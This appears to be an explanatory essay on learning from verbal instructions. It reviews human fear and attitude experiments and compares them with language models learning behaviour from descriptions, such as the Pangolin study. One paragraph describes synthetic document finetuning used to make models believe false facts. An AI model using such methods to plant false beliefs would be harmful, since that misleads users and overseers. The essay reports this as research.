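# Learning from being told: instructed learning in people and learning from descriptions in language models

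## What does it mean to learn from being told?

Instructed learning is a lasting change in how someone responds to a thing, caused by verbal information about it rather than direct experience of it. Much human fear seems to start this way. *Animal Models of Human Attitudes* (Phelps and Banaji, 2006) gives the example of people with a phobia of germs, some of whom go to great lengths to avoid organisms they have never seen and never will. Psychologists have studied the effect in the laboratory since the 1930s, partly because it bears on an old dispute about whether learning leaves behind bare links between ideas or something closer to beliefs. More recently, researchers have found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sometimes learn a behaviour from text that merely describes it.

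In a typical human experiment, Phelps and her colleagues told volunteers that they would see a blue square several times, sometimes with a mild shock to the wrist. The volunteers never received a shock, but their skin conductance still rose when the square appeared because they sweated slightly, a sign of arousal and fear. The original report, *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), also found that the left amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responded more to the threatening stimulus than to one that signalled safety.

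In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on descriptions of chatbots that do not exist. Some descriptions stated that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and others that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The researchers then asked how Latent's assistant would reply to a question about the weather, and the model replied in German. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the training text contained no example of a chatbot answering in German. The result was fragile, though. Repeating one sentence did not work, so the researchers needed about 300 rewordings of each description. Even then, GPT-3 answered most questions in German only with one prompt format. With a different format, it scored zero on German in a simpler test that named Pangolin.

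So a person and a model each responded in a way that fitted a statement, without any examples of what it described to learn from. It is harder to say whether the similarity goes deeper, and even asking requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Fear conditioning, with and without the shocks

The blue-square experiment is a variation on fear conditioning, which descends from Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs. Pavlov presented a neutral stimulus, such as a bell, together with meat powder, whose smell makes dogs salivate. After enough repetitions, the bell alone made the dogs salivate. Psychologists call the meat powder the unconditioned stimulus (US), because the response to it needs no learning, and the bell the conditioned stimulus (CS). A pairing is an actual presentation of the two together.

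In the human version, the CS is often a coloured square, such as a blue one, and the US is a mild shock. Mertens, Boddez and colleagues describe the usual design in *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*. The experimenter also shows a second square, say a yellow one, that is never followed by a shock. Anyone who expects shocks will be on edge, so the experimenter compares the reactions to the two squares. A stronger reaction to blue shows that the person has learned something about the blue square in particular. If the experimenter then keeps showing the blue square without the shock, the reaction usually fades, which is called extinction.

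Researchers can measure the reaction by asking people how afraid they are or how strongly they expect a shock. They can also record skin conductance or the startle reflex, an automatic blink in response to a sudden noise, which is stronger when something unpleasant is present. Or they can watch what people do, such as whether they press a button that prevents the shock.

A person can show learning on one of these measures but not on another. Phelps and Banaji describe a patient, SP, with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She saw a blue square paired with a shock several times, and her skin conductance never rose at the square, although it reacted normally to the shock. Yet she knew what the square meant, and when the researchers showed her the data, she told them that she had expected the shock and "turned out to be right!" Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure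 important for memory, show the opposite pattern. They have a normal bodily response but cannot report the events that led to it. The sentence "She learned that the square was dangerous" is therefore ambiguous, and any claim about what an instruction can teach has to specify the measure used.

The instructed version uses the same square, threat and measures, but without the pairings. In 1937 the psychologists Cook and Harris found that people came to fear a green light after being told that a shock would follow it. They called this conditioning. Mertens and colleagues keep the name but admit that it may be wrong, since conditioning strictly means the effect of presenting stimuli together. The name could still fit, because the words "blue square" and "shock" occur close together in the instruction, and some psychologists have argued that this closeness is itself a kind of pairing. Mertens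 and colleagues think instructions more likely work through their meaning. The question matters much more for a language model, which learns from text alone.

### How a language model gets its information

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be part of a word) in an enormous body of text, such as websites, books, scientific papers and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that came next more probable. Finetuning is more training of the same general kind on a much smaller set of text, which the developer chooses to give the model particular knowledge or a particular manner. Once training stops,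 people use the model by writing a prompt, and the model produces a continuation. The prompt affects the reply but does not change the weights.

People can tell a model something in its prompt or through finetuning. A user who writes "answer in German" in the prompt gives the model that information in-context. A developer can instead finetune the model on text that contains the information and later ask a question that leaves it out, as Berglund and colleagues did. The information is then out-of-context, and the model can use it only through its changed weights. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, reserves the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where the model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning and none of the reasoning appears in the text. His example is asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer immediately,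 a model has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela without writing down either step.

Text can also inform a model by description or by demonstration. "Pangolin answers in German" is a description, while a question followed by Pangolin's reply in German is a demonstration. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, point out that the prompts people write in practice mostly describe. They also calculate how many demonstrations an ideal learner would need in place of one description. Their learner has to work out five unknown numbers in a formula from noisy examples. Before the learner has seen any examples, a very precise description is worth about 106 demonstrations if it is certain to concern the right task, but fewer than five if there is one chance in ten that it belongs to some other task. The value of a description depends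 heavily on whether the learner has reason to trust it, because it can be about the wrong task, whereas a demonstration in this set-up is always an instance of the right one, even if it is noisy.

Researchers who want to train a claim into a model's weights usually use more than one sentence. In synthetic document finetuning, they train the model on a large collection of documents, written by another language model, that all treat the claim as true. The main experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 such documents for each false fact, including news articles, textbook passages and scripts. When challenged, models trained this way maintained the false fact better than models that were only given it in the prompt.

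Developers also use descriptions in practice. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and they write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on documents about this constitution, and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved the models' behaviour in tests very different from the training text, whereas demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often insufficient. The comparison is not clean, because a story about an AI behaving well is partly a demonstration. Even so, what a model learns from a description matters in practice.

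### Associations and propositions

An association is a link between two mental representations that makes activating one tend to activate the other. Hearing "salt", for example, makes many people think of pepper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares the simplest kind of association to a footpath, which grows firmer each time someone walks it. De Houwer's *A Propositional Perspective on Context Effects in Human Associative Learning* likens associations to wires or tubes that carry activation from one representation to another. An association can be stronger or weaker, but it cannot be true or false, and it holds no information about how the things it links are related. A proposition, by contrast, is a statement about the world that can be true or false and specifies how things are related.

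"A causes B", "B causes A" and "A prevents B" link the same two ideas but describe different situations. De Houwer borrows a medical case to show why the difference matters. A blood test finds an unusual substance in a patient with a mysterious disease. If the substance causes the disease, removing it might cure the patient. If the disease produces the substance, removing it will do little good. One can add a third possibility, that the body makes the substance to hold the disease in check, in which case removing it would be a serious mistake. The disease and the substance occur together in all three cases, so a doctor who knows only that they go together does not know whether to remove the substance.

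Defenders of association can reply that links need not be equally strong in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* notes that someone who always hears "salt and pepper", in that order, will get from salt to pepper more easily than from pepper to salt. Modern associative theories also include inhibitory links, by which one representation suppresses another. With such a link, an animal can learn that a tone means no shock. Inhibitory links therefore cover a good part of what "prevents" means in practice.

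A bare link between two ideas doesn't capture everything a person learns from being told how they are related. The order in which ideas come to mind can differ from the direction of causation. For example, a doctor may always think of the fever first and the infection second, and still believe that the infection causes the fever. Similarly, a person who believes that a vaccine prevents measles does not find it harder to think of measles when someone mentions the vaccine. If anything, the thought comes more easily, but the person also believes that the vaccine prevents the disease, which a bare link between the two ideas leaves out.

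Argument should also affect associations and propositions differently. On the traditional view, only further experience changes an association. Telling people that salt has nothing to do with pepper, or offering them $50,000 to stop connecting the two, does not weaken the link. But a belief should change when the person who holds it learns that it is false.

### What "associative" can mean

Arguments about whether some creature or machine is "merely associative" often go wrong because the word has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as separate theories that people can accept or reject one at a time. (It also discusses associative trains of thought, which matter less here.)

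In one sense, "association" describes learning through repeated co-occurrence. The simplest version of this idea, that things become linked just because they occur together, is known to be wrong. In experiments that Leon Kamin published in 1969, rats that had already learned that a light predicted a shock learned nothing about a sound that later accompanied the light, even though the sound and the shock always occurred together. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when the outcome differs from what they expected. The rats already expected the shock because of the light, so they learned nothing about the sound. Training a language model is somewhat similar, since the weights change most when the prediction was poor.

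The word "associative" can also describe the structure of the resulting knowledge, meaning that it consists of bare links. Learning by co-occurrence can produce either bare links or beliefs. Suppose that a child's father makes dinner as soon as he comes home every evening. The child may form a link from the father's arrival to the thought of dinner, or may come to believe that if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon. That belief is a proposition, however many evenings it took to form.

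Finally, there is the question of whether the physical machinery consists of units joined by connections of varying strength. Language models are built this way, and most researchers think that brains are too, though a few dissent. This settles much less than people tend to suppose, because a network of weighted connections can implement a classical computer, which stores structured statements and applies rules to them. Many who think that the mind works by rule-governed computation accept that it runs on an associative brain.

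So the fact that a language model is a neural network does not show that it contains only associations. If it did, the same argument would show that people have only associations too. The fact that a network could hold propositions also does not show that any particular network does. The evidence has to come from how the learner behaves and, where researchers can look, from what happens inside it.

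Psychologists disagree about what form knowledge takes when a person acquires a response from a statement alone. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond, in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, defend a single-process view, on which all human learning of this kind depends on forming propositions. McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and propositions*, defend a dual-process view, on which people also learn through a separate, associative process. Both views accept that people form propositions, but it is uncertain whether language models do. Training on descriptions of Pangolin might give a model something like the information that Pangolin answers in German, or it might only teach the model to associate the word "Pangolin" with the word "German". These possibilities are hard to tell apart when every description is a plain affirmative. A sentence such as "Pangolin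 never answers in German" should help distinguish them, because it puts the same two words together but calls for the opposite behaviour.

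## What fears can words alone produce?

In their 1937 green-light experiment, Cook and Harris found that a warning alone could raise people's skin conductance. The finding attracted little interest for decades, probably because most researchers studied fear by giving people real shocks. In 2018, Mertens and colleagues reported that instructed fear appears in people's ratings, bodily reactions and behavior.

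### One measure at a time

Ratings are the simplest evidence. People who are told that a shock may accompany a cue report more fear and distress when they see it, like it less, and expect a shock more strongly. In *Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation*, volunteers gave periods of threatened shock an average arousal rating of 6.8, compared with 3.9 for periods they believed to be safe. Expectancy ratings are fairly weak evidence by themselves, because someone who is told that a shock will follow a blue square can give the right answer just by remembering the instruction.

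Bodily reactions are harder to explain that way. To measure the startle reflex, experimenters play a sudden noise while the participant looks at the cue, and record the blink with electrodes below the eye. In a 1993 experiment that Mertens and colleagues describe, Grillon and colleagues told volunteers that a shock might come while one coloured light was on, and that the other light was safe. The threatening light stayed on for 50 seconds while a timer counted, and the volunteers knew that a shock could come only in the last ten. They blinked harder at the noise when the threatening light was on than when the safe one was, and the difference was larger in anxious people.

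In *From threat to safety* (2015), Costa, Bradley and Lang used words both to create a fear and to cancel it. They told people that some cues signalled a shock and others were safe, and people reacted to the shock cues with more sweating and stronger blinks. They then told people that one of the shock cues was now safe, while another still signalled shock. Reactions to the newly safe cue disappeared immediately and completely. People kept reacting to the other cue, so the drop can't have come from their getting used to the experiment.

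Phelps and her colleagues also found an amygdala response in the blue-square experiment, which suggests that a brain structure important for learning from real shocks takes part in a fear learned from words. But the amygdala may only react to a threat that other parts of the brain have identified, so the response does not show that it stores what people were told.

Instructions affect attention and action too. Deltomme and colleagues (2017) showed people a threat cue and a safe cue on a screen, followed by a small dot. People detected the dot faster when it appeared where the threat cue had been, which suggests that their attention was already there. In an experiment by Bennett and colleagues (2015), people could press the space bar to remove a cue and escape the unpleasant event it signalled. They did so more often for a cue that had appeared with threatening words.

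The instruction is usually not the only reason participants expect a shock, though. A typical participant has also signed a consent form that mentions shocks and is sitting with electrodes attached. Many have also felt the shock, because the experimenter has to find a level that is unpleasant but tolerable. In those experiments, participants learn from the instruction only that the cue is linked to a shock they already know. But researchers don't need to give sample shocks. Phelps's volunteers never received one, and in *Spatial navigation under threat*, experimenters attached fake electrodes and told participants that up to three shocks might come whenever the sky in a virtual world was dark.

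Instructions also affect fear in experiments that use real pairings. Mertens, Boddez and colleagues (2020), in *Human fear conditioning depends on stimulus contingency instructions*, checked 69 articles on human fear conditioning from 2018 and found that 39% gave no information about the instructions. In their own experiment with 102 students, more people learned to fear the shape paired with shocks when the experimenters had told them which shape it would be, or at least that one of the two would come with shocks. Some of the fear that researchers attribute to experience may therefore come from what they told people beforehand.

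### A threat of shock from a smiling face

Coloured squares and lights mean nothing to people before the experiment, so an instruction about them doesn't conflict with any existing association. Bublatzky, Guerra and Alpers (2018), in *Verbal instructions override the meaning of facial expressions*, instead used faces, where an angry expression already suggests danger and a smile suggests safety. They told 40 participants that one expression signalled a possible shock and the other safety. Some were told that the angry faces signalled shock, and others that the happy faces did. Halfway through, the researchers reversed the instruction. A similar experiment, *Reversing threat to safety*, used statements as short as "happy faces cue shocks" and later "now happy faces cue safety".

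Participants blinked harder when looking at a face that signalled shock. The instruction explained 59% of the relevant variation in their blinks (measured by partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size), but only 21% of the variation in how arousing they rated the faces. After the reversal, their ratings no longer differed between the threatening and safe expressions, but they still blinked harder at the threatening one, though by less than before.

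Facial expression had surprisingly little influence on the blink reflex. In *Reversing Threat to Safety*, the data favoured, by nearly eight to one, the conclusion that expression made no difference to how the blinks followed the instructions. *Verbal threat learning does not spare loved ones* used a harder test, with photographs of participants' loved ones. Participants blinked harder when a loved one's face signalled shock, and the researchers detected no difference between loved and unknown faces.

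### Telling children about the quoll

In 1977 the psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed that people acquire fears by three routes, which are bad experiences, watching others who are afraid, and hearing threatening information. *Fear information and the development of fears during childhood* (Field and Lawson, 2003) tested the third route by giving children between about six and nine years old positive or threatening information about unfamiliar animals. Threatening information in such studies typically mentions long claws, sharp teeth and disease. It need not say that the animal will hurt the child, because the child can infer that.

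Field and Lawson found "dramatic, and opposite" effects of the two kinds of information. Children who had heard bad things about an animal reported more fear of it and took longer to touch a closed box that supposedly contained it. They also showed a more negative attitude toward it in a reaction-time test in which they sorted the animals together with pleasant and unpleasant words.

*The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses* (Lester, Lisk and colleagues, 2015) used Field and Lawson's stories and box test with 160 children aged seven to eleven. The animals were the quoll and the quokka, two Australian marsupials that none of the children had experience of. Through headphones, each child heard a threatening story about one animal and a positive story about the other. The two stories matched in length and content, and the researchers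 randomly chose which animal got the threatening one.

Before and after, the children answered eight questions about each animal, such as whether they would be happy to find a quoll in the garden. They also put a Lego figure of themselves on a model nature reserve, as near to a picture of the animal as they wanted to be. Finally, the experimenter showed them two pet carriers and said the animals were probably asleep inside, though the carriers actually held furry toys and straw. Each child sat two metres away, and the experimenter invited them to come and stroke the first animal through a slit in the cloth. If a child had not reached in after 15 seconds, the experimenter moved on.

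The threatening story increased reported fear and avoidance, and the positive story reduced them. A quarter of the children heard no story and instead used a joystick to push pictures of one animal away and pull pictures of the other closer. Their 96 training movements changed their fears much less than the stories changed the other children's.

Parents can have the same effect. In *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition*, Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues (2024) pooled ten experimental samples in which parents described something unfamiliar in threatening terms or in neutral or positive ones. The threatening descriptions increased children's fear by 1.26 standard deviations, a large effect, with a plausible range of 0.77 to 1.75. In seven other samples, where the researchers did not control what the parents said, the corresponding figure was 0.70.

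These figures mostly reflect what children said about their fear, so the large average is much better evidence about their beliefs than about their bodily reactions. When a study had measured both reported fear and behaviour, Nimphy and colleagues used the reports. In a few of the studies, parents also conveyed anxiety without words, for example by fidgeting. Only one of these studies, by Aktar and colleagues, recorded a bodily reaction. The children reported more fear of a stranger after a parent's warning, but the researchers found no reliable overall change in their heart rate, attention or observed behaviour. That study included only 68 children, and Mertens and colleagues cite another in which threatening information about an animal did raise children's heart rate.

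Verbal information sometimes fails to raise even the fear that children report on questionnaires. In the first experiment of *The effects of verbal information on children's fear beliefs about social situations*, it had no significant effect. In the second, 80 children aged 12 and 13 heard several opinions from peers, older children or adults, and negative opinions made them more fearful. Children already have plenty of experience of social situations, which may be why information changes their fear of these less easily than their fear of an unfamiliar animal such as the quoll.

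### How instructed fear spreads, fades and returns

Fear learned from real shocks is known to spread to things that resemble the original cue and to fade when the shocks stop, though it can come back. If an instruction produced only a momentary reaction to the thing it named, we would not expect the resulting fear to do all three.

Bublatzky and Schupp (2012) told people that a shock would accompany one category of pictures, either pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. They then showed 20 pictures from each category and gave no shocks. People expected a shock with every kind of picture in the threatened category, and their brain responses, recorded from the scalp, also changed. Mertens and colleagues count this as generalisation. It is a weak example because the instruction covered the whole category, so participants only had to recognise that a picture belonged to it.

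The experiment by Bennett and colleagues is better evidence. They first rewarded people for matching certain sounds, nonsense words and nonsense shapes with one another, until the items formed groups. Then they presented an item from one group with the word "is" and nouns such as "danger" and "pain", and an item from another group with "is" and words such as "safe" and "trust". People then avoided the other items in the first group, expected something unpleasant after them and disliked them. The effect also extended to an item that merely looked like one of the group and had played no part in the training. Showing a nonsense word next to "danger" is arguably itself rather like a pairing, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the sentence worked through its meaning. The experiment does show that a fear with a verbal source can spread to items that the words never mentioned.

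Instructed fear also seems to attach more easily to some things than to others. People who are told that a shock will follow pictures of snakes or spiders react more strongly than people who are told the same about birds or butterflies, and researchers see the same difference with real shocks. *Fear learning via verbal instructions and stimulus pairings* (Mertens, 2016) points out that some theories attribute the difference to an evolved fear system in the amygdala that instructions are not supposed to train. If those theories are right, words should not produce the difference. But this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, since many people are already uneasy about snakes, and the threat of a shock may simply add to that.

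Fear learned from words alone extinguishes much as it does after real pairings of a cue and a shock. Mertens and colleagues describe experiments in which people first heard that a shock would follow a cue and then saw the cue repeatedly without one. Their skin conductance, reported fear and expectation of a shock all declined. In some experiments with adults, however, the effects of a threat resisted extinction even across repeated test days.

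In experiments, instructed fear has returned after extinction in two ways also seen in ordinary conditioning. In renewal, the fear comes back when the setting changes, for instance when the screen has a different background colour. In reinstatement, it comes back after a shock delivered without warning. This shock is real, but the cue is absent when it is delivered, so the person still has no experience of the two together.

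Mertens, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *Fear expression and return of fear following threat instruction*, also found that instructions produced fear reactions immediately, and that later information that the situation was safe could not completely override them. Costa, Bradley and Lang, by contrast, obtained a complete reversal. The type of reassurance may explain the difference, because they announced that the cue itself had become safe.

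### Are people just playing along?

People in an experiment can often guess what the experimenter hopes to find, and some will respond accordingly. Psychologists call the hints they pick up demand characteristics. Research on instructed fear seems especially vulnerable to this, since the experimenter more or less announces the expected result at the start. The first experiments on telling children about unfamiliar animals used only questionnaires, and Field and Lawson acknowledged that the children might have been giving the answers they thought the adults wanted.

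The best evidence that participants aren't only pretending to be afraid comes from the startle reflex. In the 2020 experiment by Mertens and colleagues, the noise lasted a twentieth of a second, and the researchers measured the strongest muscle response within 150 milliseconds of its start, which is hardly enough time to decide to blink harder. The shape had been on the screen for seven seconds before the noise, so a cooperative participant could try to become frightened in advance. But they would have to know that fear strengthens a blink, and if they did frighten themselves, they would no longer be only pretending.

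Compliance also predicts the wrong pattern in some results. In the experiment with angry and happy faces, participants' blinks still followed the reversed instruction when their ratings no longer did. Someone trying to please the experimenter would presumably show the opposite pattern, because a rating is much easier to adjust than a reflex.

The box test is less decisive. The experimenter has just invited the child to stroke the animal, so an obedient child should reach in quickly, and hesitation looks more like real reluctance. But a child who has heard a frightening story might guess that the adult expects some hesitation. Field and Lawson's reaction-time test helps here because its purpose is harder to guess, though a child might still guess it.

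Only a very well-informed participant could fake other effects. Few people know that a threat should help them find a dot, or that a fear should return when the background of the screen changes. Participants may well suspect that a new background means the shocks could start, but then they really do expect a shock and aren't just humouring the experimenter. So compliance is a poor explanation of the startle results. It could still account for part of the effect on ratings, which make up much of the evidence about parents.

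### What nobody has tested yet

In 2018, Mertens and colleagues knew of no experiment on instructed fear that used a sound or a touch as the cue. The unpleasant events in these experiments all came from outside the body, such as shocks, loud noises and blasts of air to the throat, so it was unclear whether an instruction could make people fear a cue for an internal sensation like breathlessness. Nobody had tested whether a distracting task weakens instructed fear, as it can weaken fear learned from real shocks. Several of the findings above, including the return of fear in a new setting and the effect on attention, depended on a single published experiment.

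How long these fears last is also uncertain. In *The verbal threat information pathway to fear in children*, Field, Lawson and Banerjee gave children aged 6 to 8 or 12 to 13 threatening, positive or no information about three unfamiliar animals. The changes in the children's attitudes lasted for up to six months, as measured by their own reports and a reaction-time test. But the researchers tested avoidance only soon after the children heard the information, so nobody knows whether it lasted as long.

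## Can words alone change automatic likes and dislikes?

People come to like or dislike things partly because of what those things appear with. An advertiser who plays cheerful music over pictures of a new soap relies on this. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, define evaluative conditioning as a change in how someone evaluates a stimulus due to its pairing with something positive or negative. In the terms used for fear conditioning, the soap is the CS and the music is the US. For many years most researchers thought that the pairings automatically built a mental link between the two. If so, describing the pairings should change what people say about the soap but have little effect on their automatic reactions to it.

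### Measuring a dislike without asking about it

People can answer a questionnaire by repeating what they have just read, so researchers also use indirect measures, which infer liking from how people perform on another task. Researchers often call the result an "implicit" attitude, but the review *Implicit?* recommends that they stop using the term. "Indirect" is safer because it describes only the measure.

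The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) describes a version in which people use two keys to sort pleasant and unpleasant words and drawings of square-faced and long-faced men. After some practice, they do 40 trials in which square faces share a key with pleasant words and long faces share the other key with unpleasant words. Then the faces swap keys, and after more practice they do another 40 trials.

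Suppose a participant has learned to like square faces, and one appears on the screen. In the first arrangement, the correct key is also the key for pleasant words, so her liking helps her and she presses it after 700 milliseconds. In the second, the correct key is also the key for unpleasant words, so her liking slows her and she takes 850 milliseconds. The score, called D, is the difference between her average times in the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of her times. If the average difference is 150 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 300, her D is 0.5.

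The test makes it harder to answer by just repeating the lesson, but conscious knowledge may still affect the result. Someone who remembers being told that square faces are good may find the first arrangement easier for that reason alone. So a shift in D shows that the lesson affects quick responses, but not what form the lesson takes in memory.

### Pairings that people only hear about

In 2006 De Houwer told people that they would see one kind of stimulus paired with pleasant things and another with unpleasant things. Their indirect evaluations shifted even though they never saw the pairings. Gast and De Houwer later changed indirect evaluations through instructions alone.

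Kurdi and Banaji compared words with real pairings in a series of experiments published in 2017 and reanalysed in 2019 with data from 2,201 volunteers. The things to be liked or disliked included two invented groups called Laapians and Niffians, the square and long faces, and photographs of young and elderly people. One group of volunteers saw 37 pairings of category members with pleasant or unpleasant pictures, with instructions that did not name the categories or mention good and bad. A second group read that they would see such pairings but was never shown any. A third read the description and then saw 20 pairings, and a control group saw pictures that taught nothing about the categories. All four groups spent the same time on the task. The lesson went against people's usual preference to leave room for change, so volunteers learned, for example, that the elderly were good and the young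 were bad.

At the start of the test, the pairings had moved D by 0.34 compared with the control group, and the statements had moved it by 0.59. Both together moved it by 0.62, so the real pairings added almost nothing to the description. The difference may be larger in children, since Charlesworth, Kurdi and Banaji reported in 2020 that statements changed children's indirect attitudes but repeated pairings did not.

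People who saw the pairings had to work out for themselves that the type of face mattered and that it was linked to how pleasant the pictures were, whereas people given the statement were told both. So these results don't show that words are always stronger than experience. But they are hard to reconcile with theories in which indirect attitudes depend on experiencing pairings.

Another of Kurdi and Banaji's experiments counts against the idea that such attitudes grow slowly with repetition. They showed 1,145 people between four and 24 pairings, and the number of pairings made no detectable difference, even though four took only about ten seconds to view. Someone who thinks these attitudes are associations could reply that an association may form at full strength almost immediately, but the associative theories Kurdi and Banaji were testing describe learning as slow.

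The statement group's lead over the pairing group shrank from 0.25 to 0.10 during the test. Kurdi and Banaji conclude that attitudes learned from statements decay faster, but this evidence is ambiguous. The control group's score also moved toward zero, from −0.37 to −0.22, and the pairing group started at −0.05, so its score could hardly move any closer to zero.

Their next experiment is clearer because 606 people took the test 15 minutes after the lesson. By then, pairings had moved D by 0.40, statements by 0.34 and both together by 0.44, and the three effects did not differ significantly. So an attitude that comes only from a description can last at least 15 minutes. Kurdi and Banaji suggest that pairings catch up with statements because people better remember conclusions they have drawn themselves.

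### Does it matter how two things are related?

"Square faces will appear with pleasant pictures" describes a co-occurrence, so a person could in principle understand it using only a link between square faces and pleasantness. Sentences that say how two things are related are a better test of whether people use more than a link. Researchers call the word that specifies the relation, such as "causes" or "prevents", a relational qualifier.

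De Houwer (2018), in *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning*, describes an experiment by Zanon and colleagues in which people saw made-up words paired with real ones. The researchers told some people that the paired words were synonyms and others that they were antonyms. If people fully took in the antonym instruction, they should have come to dislike made-up words paired with pleasant ones. On an indirect measure of liking, the instruction weakened the effect of the pairings but did not reverse it.

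Smaller differences in wording also matter. *When People Co-occur with Good or Bad Events* used statements such as "Bob predicts positive outcomes". People's liking changed more when the statements described the relation as causal than as merely predictive. This makes sense if people give Bob credit for what he causes. A link between Bob and good outcomes would not explain the difference on its own, because it is the same in both cases.

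People can also pick up causal relations by watching. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman showed 1,082 people a machine that dispensed rewards. Some stimuli activated the machine, while others were just present when the reward came out. People's indirect evaluations reflected which stimuli caused the reward, not only which ones accompanied it.

Moran and Bar-Anan's 2013 paper, *The effect of object-valence relations on automatic evaluation*, points the other way. They taught people about some things that ended an unpleasant noise and others that ended pleasant music. Something that stops a horrible noise is welcome, but it also occurs together with the noise. When asked, people preferred the things that ended the noise, but on indirect measures they preferred the things that ended the music. They evidently understood the relation, since they used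 it in their answers, but their quick reactions depended on which sound each thing occurred with.

In *How do explicit and implicit evaluations shift?*, Kurdi, Morehouse and Dunham (2023) pooled 660 results from 23,255 adults. When the relation and the co-occurrence pointed in opposite directions, the relation usually had more influence. Its advantage was 0.97 standard deviations in what people reported but only 0.27 on indirect measures. The indirect results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.46, where co-occurrence has more influence, to 1.00. The relation's advantage was larger when, for example, the things people were judging were new to them. It was also larger on the affect misattribution procedure than on two other indirect measures, the IAT and evaluative priming. So Moran and Bar-Anan's reversal is not the usual result, but it is well within the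 expected range.

### Separating the two influences

We cannot tell from an average preference whether co-occurrence had no influence or whether a stronger effect of the relation hid it. Comparing questionnaires with reaction times doesn't settle this either, because the two measures differ in many ways. In *Co-Occurrence and Relational Information in Evaluative Learning*, Heycke and Gawronski therefore estimated both influences from the same set of choices.

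In the first experiment, 95 people saw 12 invented medicines, each next to a picture of good health, such as an elderly couple on bicycles, or of bad health, such as a skin rash. The word "causes" or "prevents" appeared between the two. People saw each combination eight times, for three seconds at a time. Then the medicines appeared alone, and people had one second to say whether they would choose each one.

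The analysis treats each choice as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability R, the stated relation determines the answer, so the person accepts a medicine that causes something good or prevents something bad. If it doesn't, then with probability C the co-occurrence determines the answer, and the person accepts any medicine shown with a good picture. If neither does, the person accepts any medicine with probability B. The best-fitting values were 0.15 for R, 0.08 for C and 0.52 for B.

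| The medicine | People who chose it | Formula for choosing it | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes something good | 61% | R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B | 62% |
| Prevents something good | 48% | (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B | 47% |
| Causes something bad | 40% | (1 − R)(1 − C)B | 41% |
| Prevents something bad | 57% | R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B | 56% |

The evidence for C is an asymmetry in the choices. People chose the better medicine over the worse one 21 percentage points more often with "causes", but only nine points more often with "prevents". If the relation were the only influence and worked equally well in both cases, the two gaps should be the same. An effect of co-occurrence would explain the difference, because it would widen the first gap and narrow the second.

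That inference relies on "causes" and "prevents" being equally powerful, which is doubtful. Causing a rash may seem worse than preventing one seems good, and people may find "prevents" harder to remember. Either would produce some of the same asymmetry without any separate effect of co-occurrence. Nudler, Moran and Bar Anan (2023), in *An Assimilative Effect of Stimulus Co-Occurrence on Evaluation Despite Contrasting Relational Information*, ask whether people evaluate Batman a little more negatively because he keeps appearing with crime, even though they know that he stops it. They note that the earlier evidence for such an effect was tentative, and conclude from their own findings that the effect may be very widespread.

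### Association or a half-remembered proposition?

If co-occurrence does counteract the effect of a relation that people have understood, Gawronski and Bodenhausen's dual-process theory offers a straightforward explanation. Someone who reads that aspirin relieves headaches learns that proposition, but also forms a direct link between "aspirin" and "headaches" because the two come to mind together. The link forms whatever the relation is, and even if the person rejects the statement as false. When aspirin later comes to mind, the link activates the thought of headaches and produces a slightly negative reaction before the person has considered what aspirin does.

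De Houwer, who thinks that all such learning is propositional, explains the same effect by incomplete retrieval, without needing a second kind of learning. The person stored "this medicine prevents a rash" but in a hurry remembers only "this medicine has something to do with a rash". That is still a proposition, but a vague one that makes the medicine look bad.

Heycke and Gawronski tried to separate the two explanations by changing the conditions under which people learned and answered. On the dual-process theory, they predicted that giving people less time to study each medicine would weaken the influence of the relation (R), because forming a proposition takes effort, but would not change the influence of co-occurrence (C). On the propositional theory, they expected C to change as well. When study time was cut from five seconds to one, R fell from 0.17 to 0.12 and C only from 0.11 to 0.10.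 This favours the dual-process theory, although it was the only one of their experiments in which the three-step analysis fitted the choices poorly.

More repetition should strengthen a link, but C did not increase significantly when people saw the pairings 24 times instead of four. R did increase, from 0.19 to 0.27. The propositional theory did no better, since Heycke and Gawronski took it to imply that C should change too.

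Both theories imply that giving people more time to choose should reduce the effect of co-occurrence, because they could overrule a first reaction or remember the whole proposition. Heycke and Gawronski found the opposite in another experiment. When people had two and a half seconds instead of three-quarters of a second, C rose from 0.06 to 0.15, and R rose from 0.10 to 0.29. People with very little time may have often guessed, which would weaken every other influence on their choices. If so, the experiment provides little evidence for or against either theory.

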